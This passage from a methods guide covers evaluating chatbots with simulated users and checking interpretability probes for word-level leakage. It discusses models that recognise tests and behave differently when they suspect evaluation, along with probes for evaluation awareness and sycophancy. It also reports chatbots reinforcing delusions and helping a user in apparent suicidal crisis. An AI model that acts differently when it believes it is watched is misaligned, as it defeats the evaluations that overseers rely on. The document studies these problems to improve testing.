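- **Tasks:** the population of tasks, how the researchers drew each sample, and any weights.
- **People:** how many took part, how many tasks each completed, how the researchers recruited and paid them, and whether they brought their own goals.
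- **Simulator:** the model version, prompt, sampling settings, stopping rule and any filters on its messages, as well as every other simulator tried and its results.
- **Separation:** which human conversations the researchers used to build or choose the simulator, and which they kept for the test.
- **Assistant and grader:** the versions used with people and with simulated users, and any difference in tools.
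- **Exclusions:** how many human and simulated conversations the researchers discarded, and why.
- **Paired results:** the number of tasks on which both succeeded, both failed, only the person succeeded and only the simulated user succeeded.
- **Estimates:** the simulated, human and corrected scores with their confidence intervals, the weight $\lambda$, and the number of runs per task.

The four paired counts fit on one line and are probably the most useful item. In the example's first case, they are 58, 17, 6 and 19. If each task has one human run and one simulated run, a reader can use the counts with the larger simulated score to recalculate both corrections or estimate how many people a follow-up study would need.

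## Simulated users in health and safety evaluations

A small human sample can correct a simulated score, but researchers may be unable to collect even a small sample of conversations with people in crisis. People seldom want strangers to read these conversations, inducing a suicidal crisis to test a chatbot would be unethical, and such conversations are a tiny share of all use. That share still involves many people, and a one-page Stanford briefing cites OpenAI's estimate that more than a million users show suicidal intent each week.

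One invented message can show that a failure is possible. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* describes a test in which the user mentioned losing a job and then asked for a list of tall bridges in New York. GPT-4o expressed sympathy and named three. But Jared Moore, who worked on that study, later became convinced that simulations couldn't explain how such problems develop in real people's conversations, and began collecting real chat logs.

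### A medical trial with people and simulated patients

Medical self-assessment is easier to study because healthy volunteers can read a description of symptoms and decide what to do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial with 1,298 UK adults, then repeated it with simulated patients.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one on the doctors' list.

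In the simulated version, GPT-4o played every patient. It received the scenario and the same two questions, consulted one of the three chatbots, and then answered them. Ten runs of each scenario with each chatbot produced 300 conversations.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
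| People with chatbots | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

The simulated results were therefore too high by at least 26 percentage points on conditions and 13 on actions. People with chatbots chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a condition. A health service that had seen only the simulation would probably have expected the chatbots to help.

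The transcripts show where the human conversations went wrong. When given the whole scenario, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but in conversations with people they mentioned one only 66–73% of the time, depending on the chatbot. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. Even when the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half of people included one in their answer.

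The simulated patients had advantages at both steps. Their prompt told them to use simple language and short messages, but it didn't tell them to forget or overlook symptoms. It also said that they had no medical knowledge, but that instruction doesn't remove GPT-4o's own. A model that has read the scenario can work out the answer itself and treat the chatbot's advice as confirmation. This may be why simulated patients chose the right action about as often as the chatbots did alone.

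A builder could test the second step separately by showing people and models playing patients the same finished chatbot conversation and comparing what they take from it. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* uses a similar design, giving both groups the same four hospital discharge summaries and ten questions.

### How well the simulation predicted which cases were hard

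A simulator with the wrong average could still show which scenarios people find difficult. To check this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line for each chatbot across the ten scenarios, predicting human success from simulated success. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did ten points better, people also did ten points better on average.

| Chatbot | Slope for conditions | Slope for actions |
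|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 ± 0.34 | 0.33 ± 0.25 |
| Llama 3 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |
| Command R+ | −0.01 ± 0.51 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |

The simulation showed no sign of predicting which conditions people would miss, although ten scenarios are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. For actions, only GPT-4o's interval clearly excludes zero.

The slopes for actions make the simulation look a little worse than it is. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, simulated patients chose the right action in all ten runs or in none. Because nearly every simulated score is 0% or 100%, a slope of 0.33 means that people did roughly 33 percentage points better on the scenarios the simulation always solved than on those it never solved. Even a simulator that perfectly separated easy scenarios from hard ones would have a slope well below 1, because people's success rates vary less than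 the simulated ones.

But these all-or-nothing results are also a fault. Two participants described the same bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A simulated patient that phrases its symptoms almost identically each time may get only one of those answers, so ten runs reveal little more than one. To find such failures, a builder needs simulated patients that describe the same illness in different ways.

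Bean and colleagues conclude that developers should move away from simulations and test systematically with real users. Their trial is strong evidence against approving a medical chatbot on the basis of simulated patients alone. It is weaker evidence against simulation in general, because it tested only one simulator with a short prompt, and the chatbots date from 2024. The people in the trial were also playing a role. Someone with a real headache is in pain and may be frightened, but doesn't have to remember a paragraph of symptoms, so real patients might do better or worse than the participants did.

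*Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Researchers at a company that builds a mental-health chatbot trained a user simulator on real conversations, together with a detector for distinguishing its messages from real ones. Across different configurations of the chatbot, failure rates with the simulator correlated strongly with those among real users. This suggests that a simulator trained for one product can predict that product's failures, but the company was checking its own simulator against its own users.

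### Synthetic mental-health conversations and counselling transcripts

Researchers who simulate emotional distress also have to decide which human conversations to compare their simulations with. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, measured how much a chatbot could infer about a user from a single conversation. They needed users whose details they knew, so they used 240 profiles from a US health survey, divided equally among low, moderate and serious distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user, and GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile. A psychotherapist reviewed the prompt for the simulated user.

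The human comparison set was HOPE, a public collection of counselling transcripts. The published effect sizes convert into the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, where 50% means no difference:

| Feature of the user's messages | Chance that the synthetic one scores higher |
|---|---|
| Hedging, such as "maybe" or "I guess" | 86% |
| Variety of vocabulary | 82% |
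| Repetition from one message to the next | 80% |
| Absolute words, such as "always" or "never" | 79% |
| Negative words, such as "sad" or "hopeless" | 76% |
| Message length | 68% |
| Average emotional intensity (arousal) | 53% |
| Average sense of control (dominance) | 56% |
| Average positivity (valence) | 29% |
| Change in intensity during the conversation | 4% |
| Change in sense of control during the conversation | 6% |

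The synthetic users' average tone was similar to that of real users in intensity and sense of control, but significantly more negative. The largest difference was that the synthetic users' emotions stayed at nearly the same level throughout, even though their prompt described users whose mood would shift and who would sometimes open up and sometimes pull back.

This matters for a safety test because an assistant that talks only to users in a steady mood isn't tested on whether it notices someone getting worse. But the measure may account for part of the difference. For each message, the researchers averaged the emotional scores of its words, then calculated how much those averages varied. The random part of a message's average shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of scored words. A client who gives short answers will therefore seem more changeable than one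 who writes several sentences, even if neither one's mood changes. The synthetic messages were longer, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this. Sampling the same number of words from every message would show how much of the difference remains.

The richer vocabulary has a similar problem, because the study measured it by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words in the conversation, and that ratio falls as a conversation gets longer. The prompt may also have caused some of the hedging, since it described a user who hadn't made sense of the problem and kept sensitive matters vague.

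On average, the synthetic users revealed about as many of the 21 personal details as the real clients did (9.03 compared with 9.11), but they revealed 17 of them at significantly different rates. The severity of the user's depression came out in 86% of synthetic conversations and 27% of real ones, while the user's sex came out in 25% of synthetic conversations and 86% of real ones. This is another case of opposite errors cancelling, since the synthetic users revealed some details too often and others too rarely.

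The more basic difficulty is that HOPE records clients talking to human counsellors, while the synthetic set has a model typing to a chatbot. A counsellor asks questions that a chatbot might not, clients know that a person is listening, and speech contains many short replies that people wouldn't bother to type. Even a perfect imitation of a chatbot user would therefore probably differ from HOPE on several of these measures. The comparison would suit a simulator of therapy clients, and Wang, Keedy and colleagues cite earlier work on simulated therapy that also found too little emotional variation. The flatness is worth checking for in simulated chatbot users, but it hasn't been established for them.

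The researchers chose HOPE because they knew of no public dataset that combined real mental-health conversations with detailed profiles of the people in them. They needed profiles to measure privacy. A builder who only wants to know whether simulated users sound and behave like real ones doesn't need profiles and should look for conversations between people and chatbots, such as the logs that Moore's team collected.

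### How Transluce builds and checks its simulated users

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, had access to a more suitable reference. Its mental-health evaluation of August 2026 covers suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. The work has four main parts:

1. Transluce wrote 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult edge cases.
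2. It ran them with 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026.
3. Automated judges scored every conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The rest are less clear-cut, such as helping with a story about suicide.
4. Transluce checked the simulated users and judges with human labels, automated diagnostics and anonymised information about real use of ChatGPT and Claude.

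The last check, an unusual one, drew on real users' chats. *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned chats from a set period and sent Transluce patterns rather than the conversations themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more like real ones, and has published a dataset describing how people use the two chatbots for mental health.

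This is a good compromise between privacy and realism. For example, if the patterns show that people usually mention their distress late or in passing, a builder can correct simulated users who announce it in the first message. But summaries can't show everything transcripts would. They may correctly report what share of users hide their distress and what share ask for practical help, but not how often the same person does both.

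Under this arrangement, two of the companies being tested supplied information that shaped the test. Transluce has published its transcripts, its simulated users' personas and a template of its legal agreements, so outsiders can at least look for signs that the personas favour one company's models.

The evaluation uses the same 157 simulated users for every model, so it is much better suited to comparing models than to estimating how often failures occur. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of the relevant simulated conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce designed the simulated users to be difficult, so a 36% rate doesn't mean that the model does this with 36% of real users with delusions or mania.

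The number of conversations can also make the results look more precise than they are. If the conversations were spread evenly, each model had about 650, or roughly four with each of the 157 simulated users. A failure rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points if those conversations were independent, but about six if the same user always produced the same result. The margin for one condition, such as mania, would be wider still because only some users have it.

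The conversations averaged about 20 messages, which is long enough for a user to reveal a plan gradually but too short to simulate a delusion growing over weeks of daily contact. Axios cites other research in which chatbots were worse at noticing subtle signs over longer periods.

### Audits that search for a failure

In an automated audit, a model plays the user to draw out bad behaviour from a chatbot. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) presents one such system, SIM-VAIL, and a study in which clinicians checked its results. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, SIM-VAIL combines each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder, mania and insecure attachment) with each of six things a user might want from the conversation.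 Each of the resulting 30 simulated users had three conversations of at most ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

The chatbots' behaviour was most concerning with users who had psychosis or mania and least concerning with users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Developers can use this ranking to decide where to work first. An average over all 30 users would be less informative, because the design gives each vulnerability equal weight. If a chatbot failed 30% of users with psychosis or mania and 5% of the others, its average in the audit would be 15%. But if psychosis and mania accounted for only 4% of vulnerable users in real life, its failure rate among them all would be 6%, even if every simulated user were a perfect imitation.

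A builder who knows what share of real users belongs to each type can weight each type's failure rate by that share, as with a stratified sample. Weighting corrects the mix of users but not errors in how the simulated users of each type behave.

Petri, the Anthropic tool for provoking serious misbehaviour, searches more actively. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model then writes the assistant's background instructions, plays the user and invents the results of any software tools the assistant calls. If an approach doesn't work, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A separate model scores the transcript.

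A failure that Petri finds is good evidence that the assistant can behave that way, if the user's messages and the tool results are plausible. But the share of audits that end in a failure depends on how hard the auditor tried. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a failure, 50 independent attempts have about a 39% chance of producing at least one. An auditor that learns from its unsuccessful attempts will have a higher chance, so a more capable auditor can make an unchanged assistant look worse. Anyone comparing two assistants should keep the auditor, its instructions and its number of attempts the same.

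Invented scenarios are often unrealistic for reasons that have little to do with the user's messages. The auditor may write a company's files so that the one incriminating email is the first the assistant opens, or invent a tool result that contradicts an earlier one. More background detail, consistent records and some irrelevant material help. Petri also has a filter in which a model checks whether the auditor's next move looks staged and can send it back for revision. Real materials probably help most, judging by OpenAI's replays of coding tasks, where access to the original code and past tool responses made the imitation much harder to detect.

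Builders can score realism in three ways. A judge can read transcripts and decide which are tests, but its score is hard to interpret without real transcripts for comparison, because it may classify some of those as tests too. OpenAI's judge classed about 5% of both real and replayed ChatGPT conversations as evaluations. A judge can also compare real and simulated versions side by side, which is stricter but requires a matching real conversation. Finally, builders can search the assistant's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This method comes closest to measuring what could affect the evaluation's result, but it misses any suspicion the assistant doesn't write down.

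Different judges should do the filtering and the realism scoring. Otherwise the auditor may learn what a single judge misses, much as UserLM-2.0 learned to pass a fixed detector.

### When the assistant suspects a test

An assistant's written reasoning may raise the possibility that a conversation is a test even when every message is plausible. Even if this happened in 96% of test conversations, it wouldn't show that the assistant was convinced or that it changed its behaviour. The figure would be more informative alongside the rate in ordinary use, since a model that often raises the possibility will do so with some real users too.

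Still, such a high rate would make it hard to find out how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. In a test of 500 conversations, only about 20 would have no recorded suspicion. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, its true failure rate in such conversations could be as high as 14%.

The effect on a score depends on what the model does with its suspicion. Let $f$ be the failure rate without suspicion, $q$ the share of conversations in which the model suspects a test, and $\delta$ the change in the failure rate that suspicion causes in those conversations. The measured failure rate is then

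$$f + q\delta.$$

Suppose $f$ is 10% and $q$ is 96%. If suspicion makes the model more careful and lowers its failure rate by eight percentage points, the measured failure rate is 2.3%. If suspicion raises the failure rate by eight points, the measured rate is 17.7%.

The familiar worry is that an assistant that recognises a suicide-safety test may offer a crisis line and refuse a request it would grant to a real user. But an assistant may also fail more often because it believes the situation is invented. It might help a user write a farewell note because it takes the user for a character in a story, or misuse a password because it assumes the account isn't real. Extra caution can also count as a failure in a test of whether the assistant refuses too much, for instance if the assistant treats a novelist's ordinary question as an emergency.

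Researchers can study how suspicion of being tested affects a model's behaviour by writing two versions of each conversation that differ only in a cue, such as an implausibly neat tool result, and assigning the versions at random. The difference in failure rates shows the effect of the cue. If the model also mentions testing more often in one version, suspicion is a likely reason for the difference. Comparing conversations in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't won't reveal the size of suspicion's effect, because the most extreme scenarios are likely both to arouse suspicion and to provoke bad behaviour.

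A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort trends as well as single scores. Transluce found that newer models respond much better than older ones to users in obvious crisis, but still tend to help when the danger is hidden in a practical task or creative writing. The simplest explanation is that developers trained the models to recognise obvious crises, but newer models may also be better at recognising obvious tests, which would produce the same pattern.

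The companies that sent Transluce patterns from real chats could help separate these explanations by running Transluce's judges on real conversations from before and after a new model's release. They could publish only the failure rates, which would reveal no one's messages. If the rates fell about as much among real users as in the simulation, suspicion would be an unlikely cause of the improvement.

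## Checking interpretability datasets for lexical leakage

An interpretability dataset has lexical leakage when its wording reveals the label that a probe is supposed to find in the model's activations. Evaluations have a related problem when a simulated user's messages reveal that they belong to a test. Suppose someone building a dataset wants to know whether a model represents how rich its users are, and asks a second model to write conversations as a rich person and as a poor one. The second model may well mention yachts or overdrafts in nearly every line, much as some simulated shoppers name the item that the assistant is meant to find.

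Two invented messages from a rich user show the difference:

- Leaking: "My private jet is in for repairs, so which first-class flight should I take to Aspen?"
- Not leaking: "What's the quickest way to get to Aspen on Friday?"

A dataset whose messages contained no evidence of wealth would be no use, because the model would have nothing about wealth to represent. The conversations need to contain evidence that counting words can't pick up. For example, a deckhand might write, "The owners want the yacht ready by Friday. Is there a bus to the marina?" The word "yacht" suggests wealth, but anyone who understands the message can tell that the user probably doesn't own one.

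### A dashboard of what a chatbot assumes about its user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot represents its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They call such a representation a user model, which is unrelated to the trained user models that write simulated messages. Their dashboard showed the chatbot's apparent estimates of these attributes beside the chat window and let people change them.

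The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B. The researchers couldn't find human conversations with the labels they needed, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write both sides of 13,900 conversations. The prompts for gender included the user's gender and the instruction "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." The prompts for age allowed the writing model to state the user's age, and about a third of the education conversations came from prompts that suggested mentioning a diploma or degree.

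GPT-4 then read the conversations and guessed the attributes. Its guesses matched the assigned label for 88% of the age conversations, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. This is a sensible check of the labels, but it can't rule out leakage, because GPT-4 could agree this often only if the text revealed the label. GPT-4 also looked for unintended links between attributes, such as too many men in conversations about luxury cars, and found very few, but it didn't check for links between an attribute and particular words.

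The researchers trained their main probes, which they call reading probes, in three steps:

1. Add the beginning of an assistant message to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is".
2. Record the model's activations at the last word of that message.
3. For each group, such as adolescents, train a logistic regression on 80% of the conversations to separate that group from the others, and test it on the remaining 20%.

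They also trained control probes, which use the activations at the end of the user's last message and are meant to change the model's behaviour. At their best layers, the reading probes were 94–98% accurate and the control probes 91–96%.

Probe accuracy generally rose from the early layers to the later ones, and Chen, Wu and colleagues suggest this means the probes were doing more than picking up information from the raw text. But the added message is the same in every conversation about a given attribute, so its last word carries no information about the user until the model's layers transfer some from the earlier text. Accuracy would rise with depth even if the layers transferred only word cues.

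### Two tests with text that people wrote

In a study of real conversations with 19 participants, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average after six turns. This is very weak evidence that the probes would work for a wider range of users, because the participants were very alike. All 19 had a university degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so a dashboard that always showed a college-educated adult woman would have been right at least 82% of the time. The 78% doesn't show that the probes failed, since they weren't trained for this particular group.

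A test on Reddit comments is more convincing. The researchers gave the chatbot five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known. Without further training, the reading probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for men and for women) of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the control probe. GPT-3.5's writing habits can't explain this result, because real users wrote the comments. But Reddit users also write phrases like "my wife" or "my boyfriend", so a simple word classifier trained on the synthetic conversations might have done well too. Running one on the comments would be an easy way to find out how much of the 0.85 comes from such phrases.

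### How well the words alone predict the label

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained this kind of text-only baseline on the synthetic conversations themselves. It used no language model, only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short sequences of characters. It did about as well as the probes:

| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Words alone (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
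|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% (97–99) | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% (89–94) | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% (96–98) | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% (95–98) | 97% | 95% |

The baseline was almost as accurate when given only the user's messages, so the cues are in what the simulated user writes. GPT-4 couldn't reliably determine a user's education unless the conversation stated it, but a word-count classifier trained on labelled examples was right 97% of the time. Explicit mentions of degrees probably explain some of this. The rest may come from patterns in the model-written text that a reader wouldn't notice but a trained classifier would detect.

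Garg proposes judging a probe's score against two reference points. The floor is what simple features of the input can predict, and the ceiling is what the whole input could predict. The difference between them is the headroom, and the probe's share of it is

$$U = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}},$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy. (For numerical targets, the same formula uses the share of variance explained.) Nobody can calculate the ceiling for these conversations, so Garg sets it to 1. For gender, the reading probe's share is

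$$U = \frac{0.94 - 0.92}{1 - 0.92} = 0.25.$$

The probe therefore recovers about a quarter of the headroom, but this estimate is very unstable. The gap of two percentage points is about ten of the 480 test conversations. Across the floor's 95% interval, the share recovered ranges from 0 to 0.45. The ceiling is also uncertain, because some conversations may not reveal the user's gender. If the ceiling were 0.96, the probe would recover half the headroom. Garg therefore relies on the raw comparison for these probes.

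A probe could reach 98% whether the chatbot had inferred who each user was or its activations only recorded which words had appeared, so the accuracies neither establish nor refute that the chatbot has a user model. Deciding between these explanations requires conversations in which they predict different scores.

Garg also trained the word classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's. Accuracy was 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status, compared with 93%, 77% and 97% when the classifier was both trained and tested on LLaMa2Chat's conversations. Garg takes the cross-model result as a sign that part of the cue is the writing model's style, but changing the writing model lowered accuracy by only about five, one and seven points. Most of the cues were present in both models' conversations, presumably because both models drew on the same stereotypes.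 A dataset builder can't remove this kind of leakage just by using a second model to write the test set.

### What the steering results add

Chen, Wu and colleagues also used steering, which means changing the model's activations, to see whether its answers changed. As the model answered 30 questions per attribute, they added a multiple of a control probe's weights to the activations in ten layers. For each question, they steered the model once towards each of two contrasting groups, such as adolescents and older adults. GPT-4 then had to tell which answer belonged to which group.

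Steering with the control probes succeeded for 117 of the 120 questions, compared with 105 for the reading probes. The reading probes identified users more accurately, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how strongly its direction in the activations affects what the model writes.

The steering experiment shows that the control probe's direction causally affects the answers in roughly the expected way, which no text-only baseline can show. The experiment doesn't show what the direction represents. A probe trained on leaking conversations may have learned a direction that separates talk of homework from talk of pensions. Adding that direction could make the model write in a childish style without it representing the user as a child. For instance, when the researchers steered towards a user with little schooling, the model explained supply and demand through a story about toys, with emojis.

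Some of the effects are harder to explain as style. When asked how to get from Los Angeles to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After it was steered towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights. When one participant in the dashboard study made the same change, a Maldives itinerary went from ten days to eight. These examples suggest that the direction affects what the model assumes a user can afford, though they are only two cases.

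The steering results are better evidence than the probe accuracies that the model represents the user. A stronger test would use messages like the deckhand's, whose words suggest a different level of wealth than their meaning does, and would remove the direction instead of adding to it. If the direction represents the user's wealth, removing it should make the model's advice to rich and poor users more alike, even when both mention yachts. Researchers could also train a second probe to detect any mention of luxury goods and steer with that. If the answers changed in the same way, there would be little reason to think that the original direction represented the user.

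### Building a text-only baseline

A text-only baseline takes minutes to run and doesn't need the model's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses a good method. It trains the same type of classifier as the probe on the same data split, but replaces the activations with word frequencies weighted toward rare words. It tries single words, single words plus word pairs, short character sequences, and length alone, and reports the best of the four as the baseline.

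The baseline needs as many labelled examples as the probe, or it will look too weak. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.84 with 500 labels and 0.90 with about 5,000. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

How much the words reveal depends on the concept. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports AUROCs of 0.90–0.98 from words alone for toxicity and for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, where slurs and stock phrases provide most of the signal. For sentiment, words alone reached 0.83 and a method using activations reached 0.97, because sentiment also depends on how words combine, as in "not bad". Leakage can also depend on which model wrote the text. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy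 in LLMs* (2026) studied replies that flatter or agree with the user. A word classifier came within 0.01–0.03 of the probe on Gemma's replies and within 0.03–0.08 on Llama's, so the experiment gives better evidence about Llama than about Gemma.

The baseline should be as strong as possible while using only features that clearly don't require understanding. A language model fine-tuned on the text would predict more than a word counter, but it might do so by inferring who the user is, which is the ability being tested. Beating the baseline shows that the activations contain something its features miss, so readers need to know which features it used.

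Some probes pass this check. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a word classifier and a probe on the same synthetic data, and the probe did significantly better on separate evaluation datasets.

### Testing on different wording and misleading cues

A randomly held-out fifth of the conversations will share wording with the rest, because the same prompts produced both. A better test changes the subject or form of the text so that learned word cues stop working. Garg applied this test to published probes that classify statements as true or false. On a dataset of statements that one number is larger than another, a word classifier was 99% accurate, so a probe's high accuracy there is little evidence that it detects truth. But probes trained on number comparisons were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while the word classifier fell to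 49%. This is much better evidence that the activations carry information about truth.

Words that predict one label in training can also predict the opposite label in a new dataset. A word classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong. A probe on the biggest model scored 55% in the same test, far above this baseline but barely above chance. A probe therefore has to beat both the baseline and chance.

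Dataset builders can also include misleading cues on purpose. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it would change anything in the outside world. They tested the probes on 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer to one of these questions. One request says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need to look up current stock levels, but the request already contains the answer.

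| Share of requests with all three answers right | Llama 3.1 8B probes | Word classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test (920 requests) | 94% | 83% |
| Misleading cues (220 requests) | 60% | 39% |

The probes' lead over the baseline doubled from 11 points to 22, so they weren't relying only on the words it used. But their accuracy fell by 34 points, which suggests that misleading wording affected them too. The fall was uneven across labels. On requests with a misleading cue about a label, the probes got that label right 97% of the time for changes to the outside world, 73% for outside information and 67% for calculation, where guessing would give 50%. A builder should report each label separately, because these probes worked very well for the first label but are doubtful for the other two.

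GPT-5 wrote the misleading requests and Claude Sonnet 5 screened them, so some of the probes' apparent errors may come from debatable labels. The dataset also contains single requests rather than conversations. The method should carry over fairly easily to user attributes, using messages such as a grandparent asking about a child's homework or a student asking about a parent's pension.

### Matched pairs and crossed designs

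Tests with misleading cues can expose a bad probe after training, but a builder can also design the training data so that the cues don't predict the label. This can matter because researchers often train probes for evaluation awareness on exam questions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in layout as well as purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe and then had a language model rewrite ordinary chat messages as exam questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluations.

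Devbunova then trained a probe on four groups: exam questions, chat messages rewritten as exam questions, ordinary chat messages, and conversational text from an evaluation dataset. Layout no longer predicted the label, and the error on rewritten messages fell to 7.2%. This shows that the probe had stopped relying on layout, but it may have learned to recognise content from ShareGPT, a collection of shared chats, rather than evaluation. Both groups labelled as ordinary use came from ShareGPT, both groups labelled as evaluation came from other datasets, and the test examples came from the same sources. A text-only baseline on the four groups, or a test on text from new sources, would help to show which the probe had learned.

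The exam questions were originally more than twice as long as the chat messages (medians of 248 and 113 characters), so Devbunova selected chat messages with a matching range of lengths. The rewriting model had also filled in answers to some of its own exam questions. Before Devbunova removed them, the original probe classified only 55–70% of the rewritten messages as evaluations, so these answers had partly hidden the problem.

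Matched pairs take this control further by keeping everything the same except the property of interest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) derives its probe from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style and length. One prompt in each pair resembles an ordinary request for help, and the other mentions something like a benchmark or a test. This rules out topic and length as explanations, but the prompts still differ in wording, so a probe could succeed by detecting the word "benchmark". The paper partly guards against this by testing the probe on four separate datasets.

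Wording can reverse a result. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) put identical tasks inside several descriptions of an evaluation and several descriptions of ordinary use, then compared every combination. Two published studies disagree on whether a probe's measure of evaluation awareness rises or falls with model size, and the paper reproduced both results, depending on which pair of descriptions it compared. Dataset builders should therefore write many versions of each contrast and report the result for each.

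Another option for user attributes is to use text that states the attribute openly. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes on short introductions in which users describe themselves, with an extra class for introductions that give no information about the attribute. Such a probe learns from explicit words, but the builder knows which words and can test the probe on conversations without them. The extra class lets the probe label a text as uninformative when it contains no evidence of the attribute.

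Text from real people also needs to be matched across groups. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) found that probes could identify users' demographic groups only weakly from real conversations, but that topics differed between groups. Younger people, for example, were more likely to discuss looking for a job, so a probe for age could detect talk of job-hunting rather than age.

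### Auditing a dataset for surface features

A text-only baseline shows that a dataset leaks but may not make the reason obvious. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, use just six features that are easy to interpret: the number of negative words, whether the text opens with one, the rate of hedging, the number of words, their average length, and how varied they are. They tested how well these features separate the two classes in 15 datasets on truthfulness and reasoning, one of which was their own cleaned version of another. The results for some of them varied widely:

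| Dataset | AUROC from six surface features |
|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | 0.641 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 |
| PIQA | 0.509 |

In HaluEval QA, which contains accurate and made-up answers to questions, the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones average 2.3. Another benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its examples from this dataset, and they have the same length difference. MedHallu pairs the published conclusion of a medical study with a false answer written by a model, so the label also identifies who wrote the text. It is easy to make this mistake with simulated users, for example by taking calm conversations from real customers and generating the angry ones. The same writer, whether a person or a model, should produce both classes.

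Namjoo and colleagues also developed a method for cleaning such datasets. It repeatedly removes the pair of answers that contributes most to the leak, then restores any pairs it can without raising the AUROC above a chosen limit. On TruthfulQA, this kept 476 of 790 pairs and reduced the AUROC to 0.528.

They then tested whether the leak had affected classifiers trained on the dataset. Each classifier was a logistic regression on the internal representations of a fixed language model, much like a probe. The test used 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the surface features of a typical true one. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer 27% of the time after training on the full dataset and 45% after training on the cleaned one. Training on 476 random pairs gave 24%, so the improvement didn't come from using less data. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly,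 and none changed significantly on ordinary questions.

This is direct evidence that classifiers of this kind learn surface cues when a dataset contains them. But 45% is worse than guessing, so the cleaning didn't remove every misleading cue. A low score in the audit rules out leakage only through the six features it measures. Namjoo and colleagues cite a language model that was fine-tuned on the answers alone and reached 83% on TruthfulQA, compared with 69% for the six features.

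Pruning also works only when a reasonable share of the data doesn't leak. In the dashboard study's age conversations, where words alone predict age with 98% accuracy, pruning would probably leave very little data, and the builder would have to write new conversations.

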